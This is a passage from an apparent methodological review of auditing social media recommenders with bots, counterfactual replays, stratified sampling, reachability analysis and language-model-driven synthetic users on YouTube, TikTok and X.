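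When users chose by utility, those who started in the centre were rarely offered far-right videos and rarely chose them. To decide whether the recommender had amplified a topic, Ribeiro and colleagues compared consumption with relative utility. This is the share the topic would have if the user chose from the whole catalogue, with no recommender, in proportion to utility:

rᵢ(topic) = Σ mᵢⱼ over videos on the topic / Σ mᵢⱼ over all videos

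On average, users watched less far-left and far-right content than this baseline, so by this definition the recommender reduced it.

Whether a recommender has amplified a topic depends on the baseline. With the paper's parameters, the relative utility of far-right videos is about 60% for the user furthest to the right and about 0.01% for a user in the middle. If both watched 17% far-right videos, the recommender would have amplified the topic enormously for the user in the middle and reduced it for the user furthest to the right, while a comparison with the catalogue would show the same modest amplification for both. Ribeiro and colleagues call their notion of amplification utility-based and note that it is missing from the regulatory debate. By their definition, a topic is amplified if people who attach little value to it keep consuming it. This matches a common worry that recommenders push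 things on people who would not have wanted them. However, if the user furthest to the right watched 50% far-right videos, that would not count as amplification, even if the recommender had supplied all of them.

Relative utility also can't be observed on a live platform, because nobody chooses from YouTube's whole catalogue. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* uses a baseline that outsiders can calculate, which is the mix of Republican and Democratic videos expected if recommendations depended only on visible engagement such as plays, likes and shares. That baseline doesn't measure utility, and engagement may itself result from earlier recommendations.

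Ribeiro and colleagues call their model "exceedingly simple" and did not test other parameter values. They compare the paper to an "existence proof", which shows that at least one reasonable model can produce both findings but does not establish that this is what happened on YouTube. Differences in dates, channel labels and how the bots were trained could also explain some of the disagreement. The mechanism depends on how niche a topic is, not on its politics, so the same drift could lead a random clicker to a niche topic like Japanese carpentry.

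Two assumptions are particularly important for audits. Users' tastes never change, which rules out radicalisation from the start. And users take every video from the recommender's list, whereas real people often go elsewhere. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, relax the second assumption with an adoption rate η. A simulated shopper or music listener picks from the recommendations with probability η and otherwise chooses independently from items they already know of:

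P(item) = η·P(item | recommendations) + (1 − η)·P(item | own choice)

The simulations applied this model to Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, retraining the recommender at intervals. At the end of each simulation, users who relied more on recommendations had consumed a wider variety of items. But when η was held fixed and users were followed over time, variety fell under every recommender tested. An audit that compares accounts at one moment could therefore suggest the opposite of one that follows the same accounts for months.

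### Counterfactual bots

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined bots with browsing records to find out what the same person would have watched under a different way of choosing, which neither method shows alone. From a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected 93 people who watched far-right videos and 32 who watched mostly centrist ones. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the order that person had watched them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose among YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules.

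The researchers gave each video the partisan score of its channel. The scores average about zero across channels, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and those above 0.16 count as far right. The quantity of interest is the difference between the bot that replays the person's history and a bot that follows a rule:

gap = score of the person's own videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive gap means the person chose more right-wing content than the rule produced. The researchers ran up to three repetitions per person, for 1,304 bot histories in all, and estimated how the gap depends on the first 60 videos the account watched.

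| Rule for the last 60 videos | Baseline gap | Increase in the gap for each earlier far-right video |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first video in the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Take a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Take a random one of the top 15 on the homepage | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The baseline gap is a regression intercept, not an average over all users. The last column is more informative. If one account had watched 30 more far-right videos than another, its gap would be 0.06 to 0.09 wider, or roughly one standard deviation. For centrist users, the bots and the person differed little. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports that Ribeiro, who also worked on this study, wrote on X that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably consume less radical content than they usually do. That is a fair summary for heavy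 consumers of far-right videos, but most people watch little radical content, so their consumption could not fall much.

The design improves on following recommendations from an invented history. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a later audit of TikTok's mobile app that uses a related idea, cloning sock puppets from the same initial run to compare the app's feed controls.

Still, the person chose the videos in the replayed history while YouTube was making recommendations, so some of their apparent preference may be the recommender's earlier influence. Almost any source of videos would also look moderate compared with the viewing of somebody who watches far-right channels all day. A recommender could show that person much more far-right content than it shows anybody else and still appear to moderate their viewing.

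This also removes much of the apparent conflict with the results from the 100,000 sock puppets. Haroon and colleagues trained their very-right accounts only on very-right videos, and 65.5% of those accounts' first homepage recommendations were very right. YouTube was recommending a more moderate mix of videos than these accounts had watched, but a far more partisan mix than it recommended to the centrist accounts.

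In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 or 120 far-right videos and then switch to videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and the homepage changed more slowly for accounts with the longer history. All of these results come from desktop YouTube in early 2023 and from bots that compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

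### Real people, manipulated recommendations

An experiment with human participants can measure choice directly. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four real YouTube videos, watching up to five in all. For some participants, three of the four options took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the options were split evenly.

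Compared with the balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos in what liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. If people had chosen at random, the shift would have been about 12 points. Across both kinds of list, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4.1 to 5.3 percentage points more often than they would have at random. With a balanced list, that corresponds to a w of roughly 1.2.

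So on these two topics, a bot that clicked at random would have been an acceptable substitute for a person. But participants chose between ordinary liberal and conservative videos, and most people may avoid extremist ones much more strongly, so this does not refute Ribeiro and colleagues. Participants also saw only a thumbnail, a title, a channel name and a view count. In a separate test they could guess a video's political side better than chance, but liberal videos on gun control were particularly hard to identify. A simulated user that reads the transcript before choosing has information that a person browsing YouTube lacks.

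The experiments also tested whether watching videos changes people's opinions, which sock puppets cannot test. Slanted recommendations had almost no detectable effect on opinions. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives and some moderates moved 0.03 to 0.05 points to the right on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment assigned people a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than constant ones. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes in a single session, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

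### Typical users and persistent ones

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits are of limited use for determining how common radicalisation or filter bubbles are unless they model how people interact with the algorithm. They are right on that question, because estimating how much extremist video a typical American watches requires knowing which recommendations people accept and how often they ignore the recommender. Haroon and colleagues' figure of 36.1% doesn't provide that estimate, because it is the share of accounts that were offered at least one problematic video after following every recommendation.

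Their broader claim that audits should model preferences to represent reality goes too far for audits of what a platform offers. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examines what YouTube presents to new users in Kyrgyzstan, where parents wondered whether the site was steering their children away from Kyrgyz content. A new account has no history, so its first page doesn't depend on anybody's choices. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) even describes it as an advantage of automated audits that user activity does not obscure the algorithm's starting point.

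The claim is also weaker for people at the extremes. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. A model of average preferences would give these people almost no weight, although their recommendations matter most. When they watched an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to more extremist videos. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the study, said in Newswise's *Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views* that YouTube was still funnelling such content to subscribers in ways that were of great concern.

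An auditor can test what a platform will show a persistent user by having a bot choose the most harmful recommendation on every page. Few people behave like this, so the result doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it does give a rough idea of how much harmful content the platform will recommend to someone who keeps seeking it out. If this bot finds very little, that is much better evidence of safety than if a random clicker finds very little. The bot can still miss worse content, though, because reaching it may require choosing a less harmful recommendation first.

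A vulnerable user may see harmful content without looking for it. Somebody who has stopped watching far-right videos may still see them on the homepage 90 videos later, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots did, and may find them harder to ignore than most people would. To audit that risk, researchers need a realistic viewing history and a record of what the platform shows. They need a model of choice only if they also want to predict whether the person will start watching far-right videos again.

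When an audit needs such a model, the auditor can have a language model choose for the simulated user or train a model of engagement on donated data. Errors in the choice rule cause errors in the estimate of consumption. If 10% of suggestions are extremist and the auditor sets w to 0.1 when it is really 0.3, the estimate will be 1.1% instead of 3.2%. If the auditor records every recommendation on the page, not just those the bot clicked, others can redo the calculation with a different w. This works well for the first page but less well for each later page, because a different click would have changed what YouTube offered next.

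## Choosing which users and actions to test

The choice of which users to simulate and which actions to try depends on the audit's question. To compare groups, an auditor can build a grid, with several accounts for every combination of the attributes under study. To estimate how common something is, the auditor needs a population sample, in which each type of user appears about as often as on the platform. To find out whether a bad outcome can happen at all, the auditor can run an adaptive search, which uses the platform's responses so far to choose the next action or test.

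On TikTok, for example, a grid could show whether accounts registered as teenagers receive more depressing videos than accounts registered as adults with the same habits. A population sample could estimate how many users receive more than ten such videos an hour, if the accounts also behave like real users. An adaptive search could show whether some sequence of likes and skips fills a feed with them.

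### Grids and repeated accounts

KInIT recommends a grid when an auditor can run only a few accounts and wants to cover every relevant group. It also recommends more than one account for each combination of interest, gender, age and location. In its audit of polarising topics, KInIT ran four accounts for most combinations of topic and stance. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes a simpler grid on X, with 30 accounts in each of four groups: neutral, left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced.

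The number of accounts needed in each cell of the grid depends on how much identical accounts differ by chance. If σ is the standard deviation between identical accounts and each cell contains n of them, the standard error of the difference between two cells is:

standard error = σ·√(2/n)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that accounts with a declared age of 20 receive 12 antivaccine videos per hundred and accounts with a declared age of 60 receive 8. If σ is 6, testing four accounts per cell gives the estimated difference a standard error of 4.2, which is larger than the difference of 4. Morosini and colleagues used 20 accounts for each persona and condition, which would reduce the standard error to 1.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 36 accounts per cell.

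A grid can reduce the number of accounts needed, because each account can serve in several comparisons. With four age groups, two genders and ten accounts per cell, an auditor can compare 40 men with 40 women using all 80 accounts. But pooling the age groups hides effects that run in opposite directions in different groups. When Morosini and colleagues changed the age, gender or location that X could see, the average effects across all personas were mostly close to zero, while the effects for individual personas differed in size and direction. About twice as many individual effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance. That is good evidence that X's response varies between types of user, but weak evidence about any particular type, because roughly half of the significant effects are probably false positives.

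### Sampling a platform's population

With more accounts, an auditor can draw users at random from the platform's population. KInIT's *Social media model and user interaction prediction methods* (2026) includes a configuration for TikTok, compiled largely from marketing blogs, in which 25% of users are aged 18 to 24, 55% are female and 9.89% live in Western Europe. To create a user, the software draws an age group, a gender and a region from separate lists.

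If the three attributes are independent, the share of users who are women aged 18 to 24 in Western Europe is:

0.25 × 0.55 × 0.0989 ≈ 0.0136

A sample of 100 accounts will then include 1.4 such users on average, and the chance that it includes none is (1 − 0.0136)¹⁰⁰, or about 25%. The auditor would need 219 accounts to reduce that chance to 5%, and about 1,470 to get 20 such users on average.

Age, gender and region are probably not independent, since Western Europe has an older population than much of Asia and TikTok may have become popular with different groups in different places. Going by the three shares alone, young Western European women could make up anything from none of TikTok's users to 9.89% of them. If 18% of the Western European users were aged 18 to 24 and half of those were women, 100 accounts would include 0.9 such women on average, with a 41% chance of none. If the figures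 were 35% and 60%, the average would be 2.1 and the chance of none 12%. To narrow this range, the auditor needs figures for combinations of attributes. Morosini and colleagues had such figures for some attributes, and drew each persona's education from census tables broken down by age, gender and race.

Stratified sampling removes the luck of the draw. The auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, and decides in advance how many accounts to run in each. Small groups can have more accounts than their share of the population, as long as the auditor corrects for this when calculating the overall rate:

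overall rate = Σ Wₕ·pₕ

Here Wₕ is the share of the platform's users in stratum h and pₕ is the rate found among the accounts in that stratum. Suppose the auditor runs 50 accounts as young Western European women and 50 as everybody else, and finds that harmful videos make up 20% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The plain average is 11%, but the weighted rate is 0.0136 × 20% + 0.9864 × 2%, or about 2.2%. The auditor can therefore use the same 100 accounts to compare the groups and to estimate the rate for the population. The estimate's standard error is about 1.4 times that of a proportional sample of the same size if feeds vary equally in both groups, because only 50 accounts represent nearly 99% of users.

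Stratification can also improve precision. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes it for estimating how many comments break a platform's rules. A classifier sorts the comments into bins, and people then label a random sample from each. Bins in which almost all or almost none of the comments break the rules need few labels, so most of the labelling can go to the mixed bins. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final judgement. Similarly, an account audit can run more accounts in the groups whose feeds vary most.

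Researchers can also apply the weights afterwards, which is called post-stratification. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a survey of 274 people that included too many respondents under 45 and too few over 65. The researchers divided the respondents into eight groups by age and gender, then used census data and a survey of YouTube use to weight each group by its share of adult American users.

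The method assumes that the sampled members of each group resemble the rest of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which applies post-stratification to web pages, makes this assumption explicit. The assumption is much harder to defend for sock puppets. If 50 accounts declare the same age and all follow the same script, no weight will make their behavior typical of people that age. Weighting also cannot fix an empty group, because there is no result to weight.

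A representative sample can still miss the people most at risk. Heavy viewers of extremist channels made up 0.6% of the participants in Chen and colleagues' study of YouTube. If they are as rare among a platform's users, a random sample of 100 has a 55% chance of including none of them. Synthetic users defined only by age, gender and region can also miss an at-risk group, such as people with eating disorders. In a survey cited in *AutoLike* (Le and colleagues, 2025), 43% of 78 young TikTok users at an Italian eating disorder centre said they had been shown unsolicited content that promoted eating disorders as a lifestyle.

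Larger samples would include a few of these people, but an auditor would still learn little about them from the overall rate. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) advises companies not to use post-stratification in experiments aimed at a small group of unusual users, because it gives that group very little weight. An auditor worried about a particular group should sample and report on that group separately.

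### Archetypal users

Auditors can also find clusters of real users and imitate one person from each, a method that falls between a grid and a population sample. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) used it in *More Accounts, Fewer Links* to compare Twitter's ranked timeline with its chronological one. Twitter's policies limited how many accounts they could create, so they wanted a handful that would represent politically interested Americans.

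They began with more than 20 million accounts that followed members of the US Congress and drew a random sample of 10,000, of which 9,020 were public. They scored each user's politics by the balance of Republicans and Democrats the user followed, then built one network for the left and one for the right, placing users who scored exactly zero in both. They linked two users if they followed some of the same accounts, and measured the strength of the link as the number of accounts both followed divided by the number that at least one of them followed.

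The Louvain method, a standard clustering algorithm, then found four large communities in each network. In each community, the researchers chose the user with the strongest overall links to the other members, reasoning that an archetypal user follows many of the same accounts as the others. They checked that these eight users were probably not bots and created a puppet for each that followed, on average, 96% of the same accounts. For a month in spring 2020, they collected the first 50 tweets of both timelines twice a day.

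Tweets with links to other websites made up 51% of the chronological timelines and 18% of the ranked ones, and the share fell for all eight puppets. The ranked timelines also contained tweets from more accounts, an average of 1,169 compared with 663 in the chronological ones. Accounts that reached both left-leaning and right-leaning puppets were less prominent in the ranked timelines for seven puppets but more prominent for the eighth, the most right-leaning.

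The fall in links is convincing because it appeared in very different accounts, and later work supports it. *Curating Quality?*, which also used agents modelled on archetypal users, found that the ranked timeline showed external links at about half the rate of the chronological timeline. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit with 243 real users, also found less news in the ranked timeline.

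But the averages describe only the eight puppets, not Twitter's users as a whole. Half of the puppets came from right-leaning communities, which contained only 22% of the members. Weighting could correct this, but one puppet per community can't show how much members of the same community differ. Some of the archetypes may also not be very typical. One from the right followed only 60 accounts, many related to fitness training and the US Naval Academy, and only two of the 60 were among the most influential in its community. Picking the most central member of each cluster also leaves out the unusual people who may be most at risk.

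### A program that searches for harmful feeds

AutoLike is a system for steering a feed towards a chosen topic and mood, such as sad videos about mental health. Le and colleagues designed it to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation.

The situation, or state, is a pair of scores for the current video. AutoLike transcribes the audio, adds the written description and passes the text to a language model, which estimates from 0 to 1 how well the video matches the topic and how well it matches the mood. AutoLike rounds the scores, so a video scored 0.06 and 0.07 has the state (0.1, 0.1). It then chooses one of five actions, including liking the video and skipping it. TikTok shows the next video, and AutoLike receives a reward, a number that is higher when the new video is closer to the target.

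The program keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each of which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every video it updates one entry, using a rule called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, r is the reward, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the current value of liking a video in state (0.6, 0.5) is 0.2. The program likes a video, gets a reward of 0.8 and reaches a state where the highest action value is 0.5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the value rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.45 − 0.2) = 0.305. After many such updates, the program can choose the action with the highest value in each state. It also has to try other actions now and then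 to discover better ones.

Training on a live platform is slow. If the two scores each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 121 states and, with five actions, 605 values to learn. Trying each combination of state and action ten times takes 6,050 videos. Le and colleagues estimate 30 seconds per video, so training for one target would take about 50 hours even if every state came up equally often. They would also have to repeat the training to compare different rewards and settings, and TikTok sometimes blocked accounts that watched too much.

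Another problem with the design is that the state contains only the current video, whereas TikTok chooses the next video based on the account's whole interaction history. Liking a sad video may therefore have little effect at first and a large one after 50 similar likes, but the program stores a single value for both cases.

For the TikTok experiments, the researchers replaced the learner with a fixed rule. An account liked every video that scored above 0.5 for the target, or above 0.6 if the target combined a topic with sadness, and skipped the rest. It continued until it had seen at least 100 videos and had liked at least four of the last ten. The account then skipped the next 50 videos so the researchers could see whether the feed stayed on target. A control account skipped 200 videos, and the researchers scored its feed for each target.

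| Target | Matching videos, as a multiple of the control |
|---|---|
| Pets | About 3 |
| Sports | About 2 |
| Sad videos on any topic | No clear difference |
| Sad videos about pets, cats or the weather | 1.5 to 2 |
| Sad videos about mental health | 2 when the liking stopped, 3 after the last 50 videos |

The mental health result is the most worrying because the feed included videos about depression, self-harm and body image, and it kept showing matching videos after the account had stopped liking them. Le and colleagues suggest that TikTok personalises more by topic than by mood, which would explain why looking for sadness alone had no effect. Their account that liked sad cat videos also received about 2.2 times as many sad videos of all kinds as the control account.

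However, each target had only one run, and all of them shared one control, so a multiple of 1.5 or 2 is weak evidence. The stopping rule also inflates the results, because the liking phase always ended just after a good streak. If one video in five matched the target anyway, any given ten consecutive videos would include four or more matches about 12% of the time. The last 50 videos are a fairer test because their number was fixed in advance.

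AutoLike's search also depends on accurate scores. On 126 videos that the researchers labelled by hand, half of them about mental health, the model identified the topic correctly 81% of the time and the mood 78%. It did badly on videos with some eating-disorder and self-harm hashtags, so AutoLike could not yet search reliably for two of the most dangerous kinds of content.

These experiments show that a simple rule can steer TikTok towards some targets, but not that reinforcement learning finds routes a simple rule would miss, which would be the main reason to use it. A trained version would also need actions beyond likes and skips, since watch time was the strongest signal Mosnar and colleagues found.

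### The best chance of being shown an item

When a search fails, the auditor can't tell whether the content is out of reach or the search was too weak. With access to the recommender itself, it is sometimes possible to calculate the answer. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, define the maximum reachability of item i for user u as:

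ρ*(u, i) = max over a in 𝒜ᵤ of P(the system recommends i to u after action a)

The set 𝒜ᵤ contains everything the user is able to do, for instance giving any rating to ten particular films. After the user acts, the recommender updates its score sⱼ for every item j and draws the next recommendation at random, favouring high scores:

P(i) = exp(β·sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·sⱼ)

A larger β means less randomness. Suppose three videos score 2, 1 and 0 for a user, and β is 1. The user's chance of being shown the third is 1/(e² + e + 1), or 9%. If the user's best possible action changes the scores to 1, 1 and 2, the chance rises to 58%, so ρ* is 0.58. The lift is the ratio of the second chance to the first, about 6.4, and it measures how much influence the user has.

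For many recommenders, the scores are a linear function of the user's ratings (plus a constant). Finding the best action is then a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently because there are no false peaks where the search could get stuck. Curmei and colleagues did this for systems trained on film ratings, music listening and news clicks. They wanted to know whether people could discover what they might like, so they considered high reachability good. For harmful content, a low ρ* is reassuring.

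They found that the type of recommender can matter more than what users do. On the film data, they first measured how likely each film was to be recommended if users did nothing special. This likelihood correlated closely with the film's average rating, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for nearest neighbours. When users acted to make each film as likely as possible to be recommended, the correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but only to 0.94 for nearest neighbours. Poorly rated films therefore stayed hard to reach with nearest neighbours, whatever users did.

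The second recommender also responded much more when users changed old ratings than when they rated the films it was about to suggest. A search like AutoLike's, which only reacts to what appears in the feed, could therefore miss content that a user could reach in other ways.

An outsider can't calculate ρ* for TikTok, because the calculation requires the recommender's parameters. Black-box tests can only provide a lower limit. If some action gives a 30% chance of being shown an item, ρ* is at least 0.3. The published method also covers only one round of actions, but a harmful feed may take weeks to develop. It assumes a user who knows exactly how to manipulate the system, so it shows what could happen to a user without estimating how likely that is.

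### Why a search can't measure how common a harm is

The highest rate a user can reach may be far above the average across users. In the three-video example, suppose one user in a hundred takes the best action and the others do nothing. The average chance of being shown the third video is then 0.01 × 58% + 0.99 × 9%, or 9.5%, even though ρ* is 58%. Any rate that a search reports has the same problem, because the search chose its actions to raise that rate. With AutoLike, part of the rate comes from the design, because an account finishes the liking phase only after at least 40% of its last ten videos have matched.

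It might seem that weighting could correct this, as it does for a sample with too many young people. In principle, the auditor would weight each interaction history by how much more or less likely a real user is to produce it than the search is. The platform's own probabilities cancel out, because both face the same algorithm, which leaves the two behaviour policies:

weight = Πₜ π_real(Bₜ | Zₜ) / π_search(Bₜ | Zₜ)

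Suppose real users like one matching video in 20 at random, while the search likes all of them. A history in which the search liked 20 matching videos in a row then has a weight of (1/20)²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. A real user who saw 20 such videos would usually like at most two of them. The search never produces a history like that, so weighting can't recover what happens in it. Weighting also requires knowing how real users behave, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

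A search is therefore most useful for finding cases that other methods can examine. If AutoLike fills one feed with sad videos about mental health, the auditor can repeat the same rule on 20 accounts registered as age 16 and 20 registered as age 30, along with control accounts that skip every video. This would show whether the result was a fluke and whether TikTok protects younger users. To estimate how many teenagers get such a feed, the auditor would still need a sample of real viewing histories, or simulated users who make similar choices to real teenagers.

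## Synthetic users driven by language models

Auditors who want accounts to behave less mechanically can let a language model supply part of the behaviour policy. In the most cautious design, the model labels each item and a fixed rule acts on the label. In a second design, the auditor gives the model a written description of a person, called a persona, and asks what that person would do with the item. In a third, the model also learns to operate the app. The more the model chooses, the fewer rules the auditor has to write, but the harder it is to state exactly what the account was doing.

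Many audits use a language model only after the accounts have finished browsing. In Saffari's *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 36,971 videos for about $50. In this audit, keyword searches temporarily raised exposure to harmful videos to between 1.5 and 7.5 times the level under passive scrolling. That result depends on the accuracy of the labels, but the model did not influence what the accounts did.

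### A model that labels and a rule that acts

The labelling system in KInIT's bots, which it calls an interaction predictor, is the clearest example of the first design. A speech-recognition model called Whisper transcribes the audio, and GPT-4.1 receives the transcript, title, description and author with a definition of the account's topic and of each stance towards it. For climate change, "support" includes videos that debunk deniers and "oppose" includes videos that make fun of the subject. The model has to say whether the video is about the assigned topic, a neutral topic (cooking) or something else. A rule converts the answer into an action:

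| Label | Action |
|---|---|
| Assigned topic, same stance as the account | Watch to the end, like and bookmark |
| Assigned topic, opposite stance | Skip after one or two seconds |
| Cooking, for accounts with that interest | Watch to the end, like and bookmark |
| Unrelated | Skip after one or two seconds |
| Livestream, or longer than five minutes | Skip without considering the topic |

The labelling has to be fast because many TikTok videos last only 10 to 15 seconds, and a bot that takes more than a few seconds to decide has already signalled interest. KInIT therefore chose a fast version of Whisper, although a slower one gave slightly better labels.

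For the test on 350 videos, the researchers searched for phrases such as "proof earth is flat" and collected 50 videos on each of four polarising topics, 50 on cooking and 100 on other subjects. They checked the stance only on the 50 videos about each topic.

| Topic | Topic correct | Stance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat earth | 98% | 100% |
| Vaccines | 95% | 90% |
| Climate change | 98% | 98% |
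| US politics | 96.5% | 94% |

Adding the transcripts improved topic labels by 2% and stance labels by 6% on average. Transcripts made no difference in the later audit of advertising to minors, where stance did not matter, and KInIT dropped them.

These scores are high, but a live feed is harder than a test set in which a quarter of the videos are on the topic. The percentages fit a test of 200 videos per topic (the 50 on the topic, the 50 on cooking and the 100 others), and KInIT attributes all the topic errors to false positives. The vaccine predictor would then have mislabelled 10 of the 150 videos that weren't about vaccines, or 6.7%. In a feed of 1,000 videos with 50 about vaccines, the same error rate would produce about 63 false positives, so more than half of the videos labelled "vaccines" would be about something else. The error rate on ordinary feed videos may well be lower, but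 the published accuracy isn't enough to tell.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), GPT-4.1's labels both controlled the accounts and served as the results. The audit found that feeds quickly followed the accounts' interests. The mix of videos then shifted towards cooking on topics associated with misinformation, and towards politics on US politics. If GPT-4.1 regularly mislabels one kind of video as vaccine content, the account likes those videos, TikTok may supply more of them, and the auditor counts them all as vaccine videos. Running several identical bots suppresses random noise, as KInIT argues, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, because every bot uses the same model.

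The advertising audit was safer in this respect because a second model labelled the advertisements afterwards, using three frames from each video. Two researchers checked 113 of the advertisements and agreed with the model on the type of advertisement in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases.

### A persona that chooses the action

A fixed rule treats every matching video alike. KInIT has also built a proof of concept in which the model chooses the action. The prompt describes a person and a style of browsing. The person might be a teenager who enjoys gaming and comedy and tends to skip politics, and the style might be to linger out of curiosity on videos outside the person's usual interests. For each video, the model returns an action and a short explanation.

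As a first check, KInIT proposes measuring how many of the videos that match the persona's interests the simulated user interacts with. If the persona is interested in gaming, a bot that likes every gaming video would get a perfect score, even though the persona is supposed to replace this kind of mechanical behaviour. KInIT says that more dynamic users will need other tests, such as having people review whole sessions.

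An auditor can also specify what the synthetic user intends and let the language model work out the details. *Simulating Vulnerability*, a research project on safety-critical topics, defines an explicit policy of seeking, avoiding or stopping, which a language-model agent applies to whatever is on the screen. This method suits questions such as whether people can avoid videos about self-harm when they try to, because the auditor can define "avoid" and the agent can recognise videos that a list of hashtags would miss.

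KInIT's simulated users have no memory of earlier videos, so repetition doesn't make them less likely to like a video. Suppose a real person has a 50% chance of liking the first cooking video, and each further one reduces that chance by a tenth of its current value. The person will like about 4.4 of 20 such videos on average and has only a 7% chance of liking the last. A memoryless user with a constant 50% chance will like 10 on average. The platform then receives no signal that the user wants a change, so an audit may overstate how narrow real feeds become.

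Memory also allows interests to grow. Someone who watches one video about a conspiracy theory out of curiosity may be keener on the next. A synthetic user without memory won't reproduce this, which could make a platform look safer than it is. The two omissions bias the result in opposite directions, so an auditor can't correct for them with a simple adjustment.

In the earlier notation, adding memory changes the policy from π(Zₜ) to π(Zₜ, Hₜ₋₁). KInIT plans to add a short list of recent videos to the prompt and to update a longer-term profile after each session. *The adventures of AI agents on social media*, from the advertising group WPP, similarly describes agents that are meant to develop new interests from what the algorithm shows them. Agents with memory are useful for studying how people and feeds change each other. A memoryless user is easier to interpret in a test of how a platform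 responds to declared age, because two matched accounts will respond the same way to the same post even after their feeds have diverged.

### An agent that learns to operate the app

Both designs still need code that finds the like button, and this code breaks when a platform changes its pages. In *AuditAgent*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an agent that learns to find on-screen elements from a demonstration. The auditor performs basic actions such as searching, tapping a thumbnail and swiping, and the agent stores each touched element's position on the screen, place in the app's menu structure and appearance. If a redesign moves a button, the agent may still recognise it by the other two properties.

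The agent also plays a persona, with its assigned topics stored in what the paper calls long-term memory. (This is a fixed profile, so it doesn't make the agent bored or change its tastes.) It first searches for its topics and likes or skips the results, then browses the home page while the software records what appears. The system raises a warning when one of three indicators crosses a threshold θ, which can differ between indicators:

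filter bubble: (N₂ − N₁) / M > θ

unfairness: |ρ₁ − ρ₂| > θ

data misuse: Σ ρᵢ·ln(ρᵢ / ρᵢ′) < θ

In the first, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of recommended items on the agent's topics before and after it consumes them, and M is the total number recommended. In the second, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the feed on two topics that the agent has consumed equally, such as scientific rumours and serious technology. The third compares each topic's share before the user turns off personalisation (ρᵢ) with its share afterwards (ρᵢ′). If a feed goes from 80% gaming and 20% cooking to an even split, the sum is 0.19. If the shares don't change, the sum is 0, which suggests that the platform has ignored the user's choice.

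None of these indicators is reliable without a control account. A platform that had never personalised the feed would also score 0 on the third, and the system would flag it for misusing data. A difference between rumour and technology videos may only reflect how many of each people upload.

The two-page paper reports no experiments. Su and colleagues do not measure how often the agent completes an action, whether it keeps working after a redesign, or how closely its choices match a real user's. They give no values for the thresholds and no findings about any platform. Their claim that the system makes audits more comprehensive and representative is therefore untested. Learning from demonstrations could still save much of the repair work that made the TikTok replication slow.

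### Fourteen personas on X

Morosini and colleagues ran the largest published audit with persona-driven accounts. It took place on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 personas, and give that number as their headline figure, but only 826 ran because the rest failed verification at registration. Those 826 were active for an average of 13 days.

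The researchers drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and city from census data, adjusting the ages to reflect the platform's users. They took its politics from the Pew Research Center's typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Progressive Left". Eight personas were left-leaning and six right-leaning. None belonged to the "Stressed Sideliners", a group largely disconnected from politics that makes up 15% of American adults. The prompt gave the persona's demographics, then Pew's description of its political group. It included no hobbies, job or favourite sports team, so politics was the only interest it specified.

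Each account began by choosing whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. It then had eight sessions a day, each about ten minutes long, four on the algorithmic "For You" feed and four on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. For every post, GPT-4o received the persona, the text, the author and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. It had to repeat the post, explain its reaction and choose to like the post, follow the author, read the replies or ignore the post. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

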